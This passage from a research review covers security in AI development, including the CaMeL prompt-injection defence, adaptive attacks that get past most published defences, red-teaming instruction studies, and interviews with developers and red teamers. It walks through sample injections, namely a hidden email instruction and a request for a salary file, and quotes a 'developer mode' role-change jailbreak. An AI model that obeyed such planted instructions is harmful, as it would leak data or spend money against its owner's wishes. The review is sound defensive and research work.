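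This observational study had no control group, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to work with or without an assistant. It therefore cannot establish that assistants cause engineers to put security off until the review, although its title suggests they do. The password experiments found much the same omission before such assistants existed, so the habit may simply have carried over from writing code to writing prompts. The result is more striking because the hour began with a conversation about security, which should have put the subject in participants' minds. The finding that experience made no reliable difference means very little with only 14 participants.

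Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received ChatGPT answers that the researchers had manipulated to include insecure code. Many developers trusted the answers, including suggestions to use MD5, and did not check them properly. Security prompts and warning messages reduced the use of insecure code. Because the researchers controlled who saw which message, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the observed sessions. It suggests that an assistant could ask about security before it writes anything, for example by checking who should be allowed to edit a profile. Such warnings only work for dangers that the toolmaker has foreseen, and the email assistant's permission to send mail may not look like a coding error to anyone.

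### CaMeL: keeping a stranger's text away from the controls

Other experiments test the finished system instead of the programmer. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), describes CaMeL, an architecture meant to keep outsiders' text from controlling an AI agent. It surrounds ordinary language models with software that determines what data they can access and what actions they can take.

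Suppose the owner of the email assistant types, "Send Anna the report she asked for in her last email." CaMeL would handle the request in five steps.

1. One model, called the privileged model, reads the owner's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch Anna's last email, find out which report she wants, fetch the report, send it to Anna.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The privileged model never sees the contents of Anna's email, so nothing in the email can change the plan.
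3. When the program needs something from the email, a second model reads it. This quarantined model has no tools and can only fill in the blank it has been given, here the name of a report.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may read it. Anything derived from Anna's email keeps the label of that email.
5. Before the assistant acts, the software compares the labels with rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might be that a file can go only to someone who already has permission to read it. If the action would break a rule, the software blocks it or asks the owner.

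Suppose an attacker has taken over Anna's account. A hidden instruction in her email to forward the whole mailbox would fail, because the program has no step for forwarding mailboxes. But the attacker could instead ask for the file with everyone's salaries. The quarantined model would pass on that file name, and the program would try to send the file. Separating the two models does not prevent this, because the program was already meant to send Anna a file. The rule in the last step would prevent it, but only if someone has written that rule.

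Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email, making payments and booking travel, with attackers' instructions planted in some of the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while guaranteeing that its rules held. The same kind of agent without CaMeL completed 84%, but it had no such guarantee and sometimes followed the planted instructions. With CaMeL, the models also had to process nearly three times as much text in a typical task.

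The guarantee comes from how the software works, so it holds even if the models fail to recognise an attack, provided the rules are right and the software has no serious bugs. Some problems remain. If Anna's email contains a lie, the assistant can still repeat it in a summary. A request like "do whatever is on the list in this email" is hard to handle because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the list. And if the software asks for approval too often, people will start clicking "yes" without reading.

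### Defences added to existing models

A team that does not want to rebuild its agent can add a defence, such as extra warnings in the prompt, further training of the model, or a filter that looks for suspicious text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original researchers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had mostly tested against fixed collections of attacks that were not designed for their particular defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences.

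Together, the two papers' results favour protections that limit what a fooled model can do over protections that try to stop it being fooled. The comparison is indirect, because CaMeL was not among the 12 defences and none of these studies tested both kinds of system against the same adaptive attackers. Newer test results for Anthropic's models also indicate that models have become much harder to fool since 2025, so an added defence around a current model may do better than these figures suggest.

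The comparison is also weaker evidence for involving security early than the phrase "by design" implies. CaMeL works with existing models without retraining, so a company could adopt it after launch if it were willing to rewrite how its assistant uses every tool, write rules for each one, and give up some features. Early consultation would reduce that work, but the experiment did not measure by how much. CaMeL also still needs people who think like attackers, because somebody has to anticipate the request for the salary file and write a rule for it.

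### How instructions change what a red team finds

An organisation that tests its system must tell the testers what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much the wording of these instructions matters. The study first reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others gave no criteria for a harmful answer.

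They then ran simulations that used AI models for every role. They started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for people. A model rewrote these into 45 versions, each focused on physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, and each naming the harm as a broad category, a narrower type or a specific example. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five target models, and another model judged whether each attack had worked. After removing failed runs, the researchers had 20,812 results.

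| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded | How they studied it |
|---|---|---|
| How precisely they named the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, specific 17.3% | Varied on purpose |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | Observed afterwards |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | Observed afterwards |
| A definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | Observed afterwards |

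The last column matters to anyone using these results to write better instructions. The researchers chose the type of harm and its precision, so they can attribute differences in those to the rewriting. They did not choose the other features separately. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets it came from, and the sets differed in many other ways. Adding examples may well help, but five originals are too few to be sure.

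The precision of the instructions had a small effect that depended on the type of harm, and no single level was best for every type. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with broad instructions, 16.0% with narrower ones and 22.7% with specific ones.

Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, while changing the target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. The choice of harm to look for therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of model to test. However, the four features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in results. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues used a more advanced commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

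Human testers might respond differently, because they can ask what an instruction means, get bored with it, or follow up something odd that it never mentioned. The simulations also tested for harmful text from a model, whereas the refund agent's biggest risk is a harmful action. Even so, if the shop's instructions tell testers to look for offensive replies, a clean report won't show whether the agent gives false refunds. The shop's fraud staff could correct the instructions with one sentence before testing starts.

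### The effect of earlier consultation is untested

None of these experiments tested whether consulting security staff earlier makes a deployed AI system safer. The password studies varied a sentence in a job description and gave the programmers no specialist to consult. The CaMeL paper compared architectures, and Feffer and colleagues compared instructions. Early consultation could lead to all of these changes, but a specialist might also give bad advice, or good advice that the product manager ignores.

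Researchers could directly test whether the timing of security advice matters by recruiting teams to build the refund agent and giving each team one day with a security specialist. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get that day before they settled the agent's permissions, and the other half would get it just before launch. Both groups need the same amount of help, or the experiment would measure the value of advice instead of its timing. A red team would then attack every agent without knowing which group had built it.

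Suppose attackers could obtain a false refund from 60% of the agents whose teams got advice late and 30% of those whose teams got it early. The researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If early advice reduced the figure only to 45%, they would need about 173 in each. By comparison, Naiakshina and colleagues hired 43 freelancers, one at a time, for a job that took most of them a few days.

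Even that experiment would only test systems in a laboratory. To learn about deployed systems, researchers would have to follow real products for months and count successful attacks, including those that the companies would prefer not to report. They would also need companies willing to decide at random when their security staff first see a product.

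## Interviews with the people who build AI systems

The programmers in the password experiments worked without colleagues, managers or a security department. To find out how these affect security, researchers have interviewed people who build AI systems for a living. The first studies, published between 2020 and 2023, mostly concern models that sort images, forecast sales or predict prices. The technology has changed so much that these studies are now out of date, but they explain in detail how a project can end up without security input even when nobody objects to having it.

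### Two early studies

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning* on interviews that Microsoft staff held at 28 organisations. At each organisation, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing its systems. Sometimes one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. The interviewers asked how the organisations protected their models and which kind of attack would harm them most.

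All 28 organisations said that the security of AI mattered to their business. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked futuristic. Spending a security budget on phishing and malware was probably sensible in 2020.

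Ten organisations were most worried about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A financial technology company mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. Prompt injection was not on the interviewers' list of attacks.

Many of the security analysts also expected popular machine-learning libraries to already resist such attacks, because companies like Google and Facebook had published the libraries. Ten organisations rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

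*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) examines how developers picture attacks on machine learning systems. Two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so the researchers interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant described a project, drew its steps on a shared digital whiteboard and marked where an attack might come from. The interviewers then described particular attacks and asked how they might happen in that project.

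Participants often confused attacks on the model with ordinary security problems. One such attack was a backdoor, in which an attacker plants a pattern during training that later makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. When one participant heard the word "backdoor", he drew an arrow to the Python packages his team used, since one of them might contain malicious code. Malicious packages are a real danger, but a team that thinks of backdoors only in this way will not check its training data.

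Four of the 15 participants said attacks on models were somebody else's responsibility, and seven doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to carry them out. Eight mentioned measures that would make an attack harder, such as having a person check the model's output, but had often introduced these measures for other reasons. A team that doesn't know its manual check is also a defence may drop it to save money. One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had already seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning.

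The developers had one advantage over the researchers who study such attacks, which was that they already saw their work as a system. Many participants described whole workflows, six of them with several uses of machine learning, while academic papers mostly examined a single model in isolation. Majumdar and colleagues think red teams should also look at the whole system.

### Three barriers in the way of a defence

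In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why companies leave their models undefended. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each $89 for an interview. The advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people interested in it. The participants had between one and 14 years' experience, in work such as valuing property, recommending bank products and transcribing conference calls. The interviewers began with each person's training and current project, to see whether participants would mention security unprompted. They asked about attacks on models only at the end, and gave everyone a definition of such attacks.

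Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Mink and colleagues found three successive barriers to defending against these attacks. Developers may not know that the attacks exist, those who do may not be able to work out whether their own system is at risk, and those who can may not get their organisation to act.

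The first barrier was that participants had little exposure to attacks on models. There is more new material on machine learning than anyone can follow, so they learned what a project, compliance course or degree required, which almost never included such attacks. Company security training dealt with passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across the subject at university. Each could name a threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence in detail. Others had heard about it by chance on podcasts or blogs. The defences were in research papers, which many participants found hard to understand and harder to apply.

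Participants usually learned new things from colleagues, but only one, at a defence contractor, worked with specialists in securing machine learning. Some companies held lunchtime talks or programming competitions to spread ideas between teams. No participant reported that these events had covered attacks on models or involved the security team. Several became interested as soon as the interviewer explained the attacks, so even one talk about them might have helped. Others still considered cybersecurity a separate field and did not want to learn about it.

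The second barrier was that participants had no means of assessing the risk. One of the 21 had proactively tested a model for adversarial risks, and none monitored a deployed model for attacks. They tested their models constantly, but for accuracy on ordinary data, and a very accurate model can still be easy to fool. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break his model with any input. This resembles red teaming, but people who don't know the established attacks are unlikely to find the subtler ones. Those who monitored their models watched for changes in the data or falling accuracy, or waited for customers to complain. They might have noticed an attack that damaged overall performance, but they would probably have missed one that changed a single decision.

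Some participants were confident in their security for the wrong reasons. One, whose company let outsiders send inputs to its models and see the results, thought that only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could create adversarial examples. An attacker can often create them just by sending inputs and studying the results. Another, whose models used sensitive financial data, relied on the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models. But clients could query those models, and a dishonest client might extract some of the data through normal-looking queries. A specialist could have corrected either mistake, but people who believe they are protected have no reason to consult one.

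The third barrier was the way organisations separate their teams. In a poisoning attack, for example, an attacker plants false examples in the data one team collects, a second team trains a model on that data, and the wrong answers appear in a product that a third team may run. Someone has to understand all three teams' work to see the whole attack. Participants who trained models often did not know how the data had reached them, and several assumed it was safe because it was internal. Security staff were even more distant. One data scientist and manager in banking said of the security team, "We have never worked on a project together." Developers are unlikely to invite security staff they have never met, and security staff cannot ask to review a project they don't know about.

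Only one participant's company had a dedicated team for attacks on models. At most of the others, nobody was clearly responsible for them. A few people acted on their own initiative, including one who removed private information from a dataset. Others did their assigned tasks and assumed that the rest was the job of the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. Any of them might have known nothing about such attacks.

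Participants didn't have time before their deadlines to learn which defence to use and then build it, so they left security out. Hiring people who already knew which defence to use would have been expensive. The participant at the defence contractor thought it would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Many participants hoped to find a ready-made defence in a software library or on their cloud platform, but none of them knew of one.

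Accuracy targets worked against security more directly, because some defences make a model slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs. One analyst said a bank would not accept this, since less accurate predictions would lose it money, and the security staff should adapt instead. A security adviser on such a project has to argue for a worse result on the measure everyone else uses to judge the work. The loss appears in the next test report, even though the benefit may never be visible. Another participant thought customers would accept some loss of accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project. But somebody would have to assess the threat before they could persuade customers, and almost nobody in the study could do that.

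### What later studies found

Training and support have improved since then, but unevenly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found meaningful progress, but also limited training and uneven support from organisations. The review covers responsible AI as a whole, while three newer studies deal more directly with attacks.

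Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024 about risks to privacy. Fourteen had worked with AI for at least ten years, and 13 had doctorates. Most knew about the protections that researchers recommend, but few had used any beyond familiar ones such as anonymising data. Lack of exposure therefore explains less here than it did in the Upwork study. However, the participants had received the questions in advance, which may have made them seem better informed than they were.

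Klymenko and colleagues also asked participants to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency, with 1 as the most urgent. Attacks that extract private information from a model ranked last, with an average of 3.28, and only one person put them first. Misuse of AI, for instance to make deepfakes, ranked as the most urgent, with an average of 2.72. The averages are close together because the developers disagreed widely. Some considered extraction attacks less urgent because they require skill and are uncommon, and one said they mattered little in controlled environments. That may be correct for an internal tool, but the company would need to reconsider if it later opened the tool to customers.

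One developer thought companies could deal with leaks of training data if they were not in a hurry to release their models. They could do this with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that results reveal little about any one person. The developer already knew of a suitable defence, so the obstacle was again the schedule.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, compared professionals with students. For the industry study, 12 people completed a ten-minute online questionnaire, although the paper in places calls the study interviews. The researchers recruited some of these respondents at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Respondents with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically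 significant difference.

This is very weak evidence that security training teaches people to worry about attackers, though the idea seems plausible. Ten of the 12 respondents had worked in machine learning, which left only two people without that experience to compare them with. For education, the p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a pattern at least this strong, was 0.035 in security and 0.056 in machine learning. Those results are almost the same, although they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither would be significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons that Kakkad and colleagues made. About two-thirds of respondents expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance, so the worry about accuracy remained.

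In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers of AI agents in China. The developers worked alone or in small teams on their own products, and only one had a background in security or privacy. Many built their agents on other companies' models or on platforms that require little programming.

Only one developer mentioned prompt injection without being asked, although eight recognised that users could attack an agent with crafted prompts. One of them had seen it happen. A user posted a comment that began with "developer mode" and told an AI-controlled digital human that it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, and it started meowing. The same attack would be more serious if the digital human could spend money.

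Nine of the 28 interviewees put off security and privacy work until their product had grown or faced a definite threat. They said they took this functionality-first approach because they had little time and first needed a product that people would use. Some thought a project with few users did not need such protection. Ten passed at least part of the responsibility to platforms, model suppliers or users. Six did not add certain protections of their own because they assumed reputable services were secure, and 21 rarely read a service's documents, such as its privacy policy, before building on it.

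Twenty-one of these developers still took precautions at the design stage, such as collecting less data or choosing a supplier with a good reputation. Many saw themselves as fellow users of their products, so they thought about what would upset a user, such as a leaked identity or unsafe answers to a child. This led to some good decisions, but it did little to help them anticipate what an attacker might try. Ten restricted their agents to fixed workflows because they did not trust the model to behave reliably. That also limits what an attacker can make an agent do, so some of them had probably improved their security without intending to, much like the start-ups with manual checks.

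### When another company supplies the model

A team that buys its model avoids some of the choices that troubled Mink's participants. The shop with the refund agent does not collect the model's original training data, so it can do little about poisoning there. It also doesn't usually have to decide whether to give up some accuracy for a more resistant model, because the supplier has already made that choice. Newer models are also much harder to fool, and the shop gets this improvement without employing anyone who understands it.

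Testing has become easier too. Attacking an image classifier usually required mathematics or specialised software, but anyone can try to attack a language model by typing a sentence, as the user with the cat joke did. A small team can learn something about its risk in an afternoon, even if it will miss attacks an expert would find. Lack of skill is now a weaker excuse for not testing at all, but Zhang and colleagues found that independent developers consistently left out risk assessments and automated security tests.

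The confusion over responsibility has probably got worse. In the earlier studies, people passed the problem to a colleague or another department, and a manager could have brought them together. A developer who leaves it to a model supplier is relying on a company that may know nothing about the product. The supplier cannot tell that the shop has connected the model to a payment system, or that the model will receive emails from strangers. Some of Zhang's participants complained that suppliers used their terms of service to pass liability back to developers. Each side can then blame the other, and neither has examined how an email could lead to a refund.

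*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* points out that suppliers and customers of older online services commonly divide these duties explicitly. It argues that researchers should give developers ready-made protections, such as a simple command that puts an agent in a sealed environment. Mink's participants had wanted something similar. A sealed environment would limit the damage from malicious code, but the shop would still have to decide whether an agent should be able to pay refunds.

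### Ordinary software teams have many of the same problems

Many of these problems also occur in software development outside AI. Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025), in *Security Debt in Practice*, interviewed 22 software practitioners in ten countries about security debt, meaning unresolved weaknesses that build up over time. Twelve blamed a lack of time, usually because of deadlines. Eleven blamed poor or missing security requirements, often because the team had put functional requirements first. Some reported weaknesses to another team and never learned whether anyone had fixed them.

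Only five of Boufaied's participants named a lack of technical expertise as a cause. Most could also name a likely attack, usually SQL injection or something similar. In the Upwork study, by contrast, nearly half the participants did not know that the whole category of attack existed. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers asked different questions and eight of Boufaied's participants worked in security. A few also worked with AI. Still, it suggests that unfamiliarity with the attacks was the part of the problem most specific to AI, while deadlines and missing requirements affect all software.

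Open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change, offers another comparison because volunteers write much of it. *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard* (Kaur, Powers and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 open-source developers about threat modelling. Almost all of them thought about threats informally, as problems occurred to them. They saw structured methods as extra work with limited benefit, and their projects often lacked security expertise. Commercial pressure therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since volunteers may also skip a formal threat model if they do not expect to learn much from it.

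Ordinary software companies have had longer to work on security, and some began only after a crisis. In 2001, a computer worm called Code Red struck Microsoft's server software. Early the next year, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired its developers with security experts to fix known flaws. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, this collaboration grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, which sets out security practices for each stage of a project and which many other companies later adopted in some form. The number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and its successor, Windows Vista. Much else changed between those two products, so the process may not account for the whole drop.

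Every organisation in the 2020 interviews knew this process, though some followed it more closely than others, but most had no suitable tools for protecting their models. Good security practice in ordinary software alone therefore did not prepare them to protect AI systems. Access to security experts is a problem in both fields. Mink and colleagues cite a survey in which app developers updated the security of their products more often when security experts were involved, but fewer than a quarter had access to one.

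### How far the numbers can be trusted

In the start-up study, four of 15 people (27%) passed on responsibility for attacks, as did ten of 28 (36%) in the Chinese study. These figures do not establish a rise, because the first group worked for European companies, the second were independent developers in China, and the interviewers asked them about different things. Even with identical questions and random samples, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

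The most striking result in the Upwork study, that none of the 21 participants monitored their models for attacks, has a similar weakness. Even if 13% of all such practitioners monitored for attacks, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about one time in 20. This sample was not random either, because everyone in it had a profile on a freelancing site and nobody was older than 37. The researchers kept interviewing until new conversations produced no new reasons for leaving security out. That approach is good for finding out how security gets left out, but larger questionnaires with sound samples are better for estimating how often it happens.

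Interviews are much better than questionnaires at revealing causes. A questionnaire might have recorded that the participant with the exposed models was "not concerned" about adversarial examples, but only a conversation could establish that this was because the participant was mistaken about where the attacker had to be. People also tend to present their work favourably to an interviewer, so they are probably telling the truth when they admit that nobody was responsible for a model. Their claims to have good protection deserve more suspicion.

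Most of these accounts come from only one side, however. Siva Kumar and colleagues chose to interview both a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, but Mink and colleagues heard about distant security teams only from the people who built the models. A security engineer at the same bank might give a different account, such as having asked to see a model and never received an answer.

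## Interviews with red teamers

Builders can explain why they never asked for security advice, but red teamers know more about what happens to a specialist who finds a serious problem. The fullest account comes from Ren and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers.

The researchers found participants through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to introduce others. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15, which lasted 46 minutes on average, formed the main study. Of the 15 participants in the main study, six worked for technology companies, two for outside firms that companies hire to test their systems, two on government projects, and five as university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had tested AI for less than a year. The interviewers asked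 about a typical working day, the tools participants used, and how they dealt with other departments before and after finding a risk. Two researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

People who recruit their acquaintances tend to bring in others with similar jobs and complaints, so the study cannot establish how common any experience is, even in China. It also concentrates on harmful text and images. Ren and colleagues left out two people who tested AI in textile factories because that work did not concern harm to users. The study is therefore less informative about an agent with permission to send mail or pay refunds.

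### When the red team arrives

Ren and colleagues report that red teaming often began after the software had been built (N=11) and occasionally just before public release (N=4). They do not say what total these counts are out of. The counts add up to 15, the size of the main study, so they probably counted each participant once, which would mean nobody described an earlier start. But the four may instead be among the eleven.

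The result is harder to interpret because five of the 15 interviewees were university researchers. They usually test a model that someone else has already finished, so a late start in their work is not a company's decision. At most ten interviewees could describe how an organisation schedules its own tests, and the paper does not break the counts down by employer.

The study suggests that a team can consult outside experts at the design stage and still get no security input. One company developing a therapy chatbot invited psychologists while the product was still a mock-up. They advised on the therapy, but nobody reported that they were asked to think about attackers.

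*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews with people including industry practitioners, auditors and academics. The interviews it quotes date from 2023. Most practitioners thought red teaming worked best before release but after other assessments. One explained that by then the team knows what the application is for and who will use it. Another said her team did a full exercise only for major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments.

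A security practitioner in the same study gave another reason for involving red teams late: risk assessments and routine scans should catch the ordinary problems first, leaving the red team free to look for things nobody has considered. This division of work is sensible as long as somebody does the earlier part, but Ren and colleagues report no earlier adversarial review at their participants' organisations. A red team's late arrival becomes a bad sign when its members are the first people on the project to think about attackers.

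### Resistance: a flaw in weather software

Ren and colleagues name three patterns that weaken red teaming. One is "organisational resistance", when testers find a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to fix it. Their main example comes from a 22-year-old who worked for an outside testing firm and helped attack weather-prediction software.

His team got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. They also generated fake reports of weather disasters with entertaining details, which managers liked at first and considered using to promote the product on social media. But the testers had also found that they could break into the systems behind the software, and that the blue team could not fix the weakness because it was in the architecture. As the implications became clear, the managers were furious, ordered the testers to stop the attacks and wanted the blue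 team to win. Later, several leaders hinted that the team's approach to testing was unsustainable.

Ren and colleagues describe the angry people as leaders in one passage and as clients in another, so it is unclear who they were. The difference matters because a client who owns the software can decide to live with a flaw, but a testing firm's boss who wants to keep a contract has no authority to accept that risk for the client.

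Another contractor described a milder case. On the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

Ren and colleagues attribute such resistance partly to the money already spent on development and partly to red-team findings that challenge product plans and the people who made them. This could explain the weather case, but there are other possible explanations. Rebuilding the architecture might have cost more than the product was worth. If the software was already in use, the managers also had good reason to stop people from switching off its sensors. None of the managers who gave these orders took part in the study, so the accounts of their motives come from the people they overruled. The researchers also did not check whether anyone exploited the flaws after the products were released.

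A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually had a somewhat different experience. Her team flooded the app with commands and tried it on weak network connections. The first results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the app's maker under a lot of pressure. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The results were probably harder to dismiss because another company had set the standard.

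### Mediocrity: testing for a list of words

Some testers never find anything that would start such an argument, because their job is only to satisfy a regulator. Ren and colleagues call this "organisational mediocracy", meaning that a company removes only the worst problems.

One participant worked for a social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues each monitored part of a list of keywords, and their discussions covered only those words. A risk management expert did similar work on a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion online, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

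A list of banned words makes a test easy to repeat, and a company that must keep certain words out of its product needs one. But a refund agent could pay false claims without using any of those words. The company would then have completed its test while the danger remained, which is an example of means-ends decoupling. A keyword test also requires only a finished product, so a company that thinks of red teaming this way has little reason to invite testers earlier.

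An employee of an online retailer said her company put its shareholders first because safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. The company would not be the least compliant, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least." She thought the safest company would have to give customers a worse experience. Aiming to be second least compliant works only while some competitor behaves worse, and if several companies do it, each can lower its standards as the others do. This is one person's account of one company, so it illustrates the incentive but doesn't show how many companies follow it.

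The government keyword lists are specific to China, but testers elsewhere also borrow other people's definitions of harm. Ten of the 22 people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reused existing collections of attack prompts. One did so to compare results fairly with earlier papers that had used the same collection. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels, but participants rarely questioned inherited definitions. A company that uses such a collection may end up with a test as narrow as the keyword lists, even though no regulator requires it.

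### Inertia: knowing the developers too well

A red team may also find little because the organisation's habits discourage it from looking properly. Ren and colleagues call this "organisational inertia" and give two rather different examples.

A university researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, run into defences the developers have prepared, and become less creative. A manager told the people testing a government chatbot to use their imaginations, because the engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. That advice assumes the fixes worked, which a red team should check.

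These problems need nearly opposite changes. The researcher's colleagues needed ideas from outside, while the chatbot's testers needed permission to retry old attacks. Labelling both "inertia" hides this difference, and a manager who simply demands more originality would make the second problem worse.

In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and worked out how to defend it. One tester spent his days reading about new threats, planning and running attacks, and writing reports that suggested improvements. This helps because someone who understands the system can propose a repair that the developers will accept. The practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed saw the same trade-off: testers who know too little about a model struggle to decide where to start, while those who know it too well grow complacent and look for familiar kinds of failure.

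Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers throughout development. This would bring the red teamers even closer to the developers and make an outsider more useful for the final test.

### Six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers

On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. On another, the red team consisted of four part-time interns.

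A red team can be smaller than the blue team without being at a technical disadvantage, because attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to protect all of them. The difficulty comes when the testers present their findings. In this project, six people at the start of their careers had to tell seventeen senior colleagues that something was wrong with their design, and they may have depended on some of those colleagues for their next job. The contractor who described the project said that the red team felt social pressure throughout such tests because the blue team usually had more people. His boss had also hinted at the beginning that they should not be too harsh.

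The same contractor used ChatGPT to make up for his team's small size. The testers wanted to feed a model large amounts of misinformation but had few convincing examples, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team eventually began to lead the exercises. Yet his boss wanted the blue team to win, and being good at attacking a system evidently did not give him the authority to have it changed.

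Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, but their participants reported teams of four to 50 people. The paper reports the size of the opposing blue team only for the government project, so the claim that red teams are usually outnumbered depends mostly on one man's experience. The team of 50 belonged to the social media company where testers divided up the keywords, which suggests that a large team can still have a very narrow job.

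The testers' inexperience may partly reflect how new the work is. Among the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, six had about two years' experience of red teaming language models, seven had one year, and many had only a few months. An organisation might have had trouble finding a senior AI red teamer, but it could still have put a senior manager in charge of presenting the junior testers' findings.

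### Working with harmful material

People who test for harmful content have to look at it, but most of the companies in the Chinese study offered them no formal psychological support. One tester said that his company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Another found the long hours of labelling harmful material mentally exhausting.

At one company, men who were uncomfortable reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This account comes from one of only two women in the main study, so it is weak evidence about other companies.

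*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on how the work affects people psychologically. Content moderators, who review what users post online, face some of the same risks. But as *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out, red teamers also play a part in conversations with the model and so help create the material that distresses them.

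This discomfort may also affect what red teamers find. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 industry practitioners use a tool that rewrites attack prompts from the point of view of an invented persona. Ten of them based at least one persona on themselves. Participants who wrote as "I" were more reluctant to push the model towards harmful content than those who wrote about someone else. One said that writing in the first person felt too close and that they kept pulling back. The sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers did not measure how many weaknesses participants missed because of this caution. Still, the study suggests that a tester's unease can leave gaps in a test, which gives companies a practical as well as an ethical reason to look after their testers.

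### Whose experience informs the tests

Few of the red teamers in China used research about the people who would use the product. When the interviewers asked the red teamers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers: people who easily believe others, teenagers, or the shop's customers. One tester said he tried to take the user's perspective, but he had to imagine what that was.

One exception was a contractor whose firm recruited unusually aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers to cause disruption. His team also surveyed users and concluded that an elderly person who once received false information from a system such as an AI weather alert was unlikely to trust it again. A tester who considered only whether a false alert was possible would miss this lasting loss of trust.

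The therapy company learned that experts cannot always speak for users. Its psychologists supplied questionnaires that worked well when a person administered them, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system asked the questions, so the company shortened them. It also arranged for a counsellor to help any test user who showed signs of distress.

Teams outside China also leave users out. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their 22 participants, who lived in eight countries, often tested for risks to people in general without asking who was most likely to be harmed. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. One participant who built a set of prompts about social stigmas kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Nineteen tested single prompts, although a model may refuse a dangerous request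 at first and then answer it over several turns.

Fifteen of these participants were doctoral students. Their choices matter to companies that download their prompts, but they could say little about when a company brings in its red team or whether managers listen to it.

### Red teamers at Western companies

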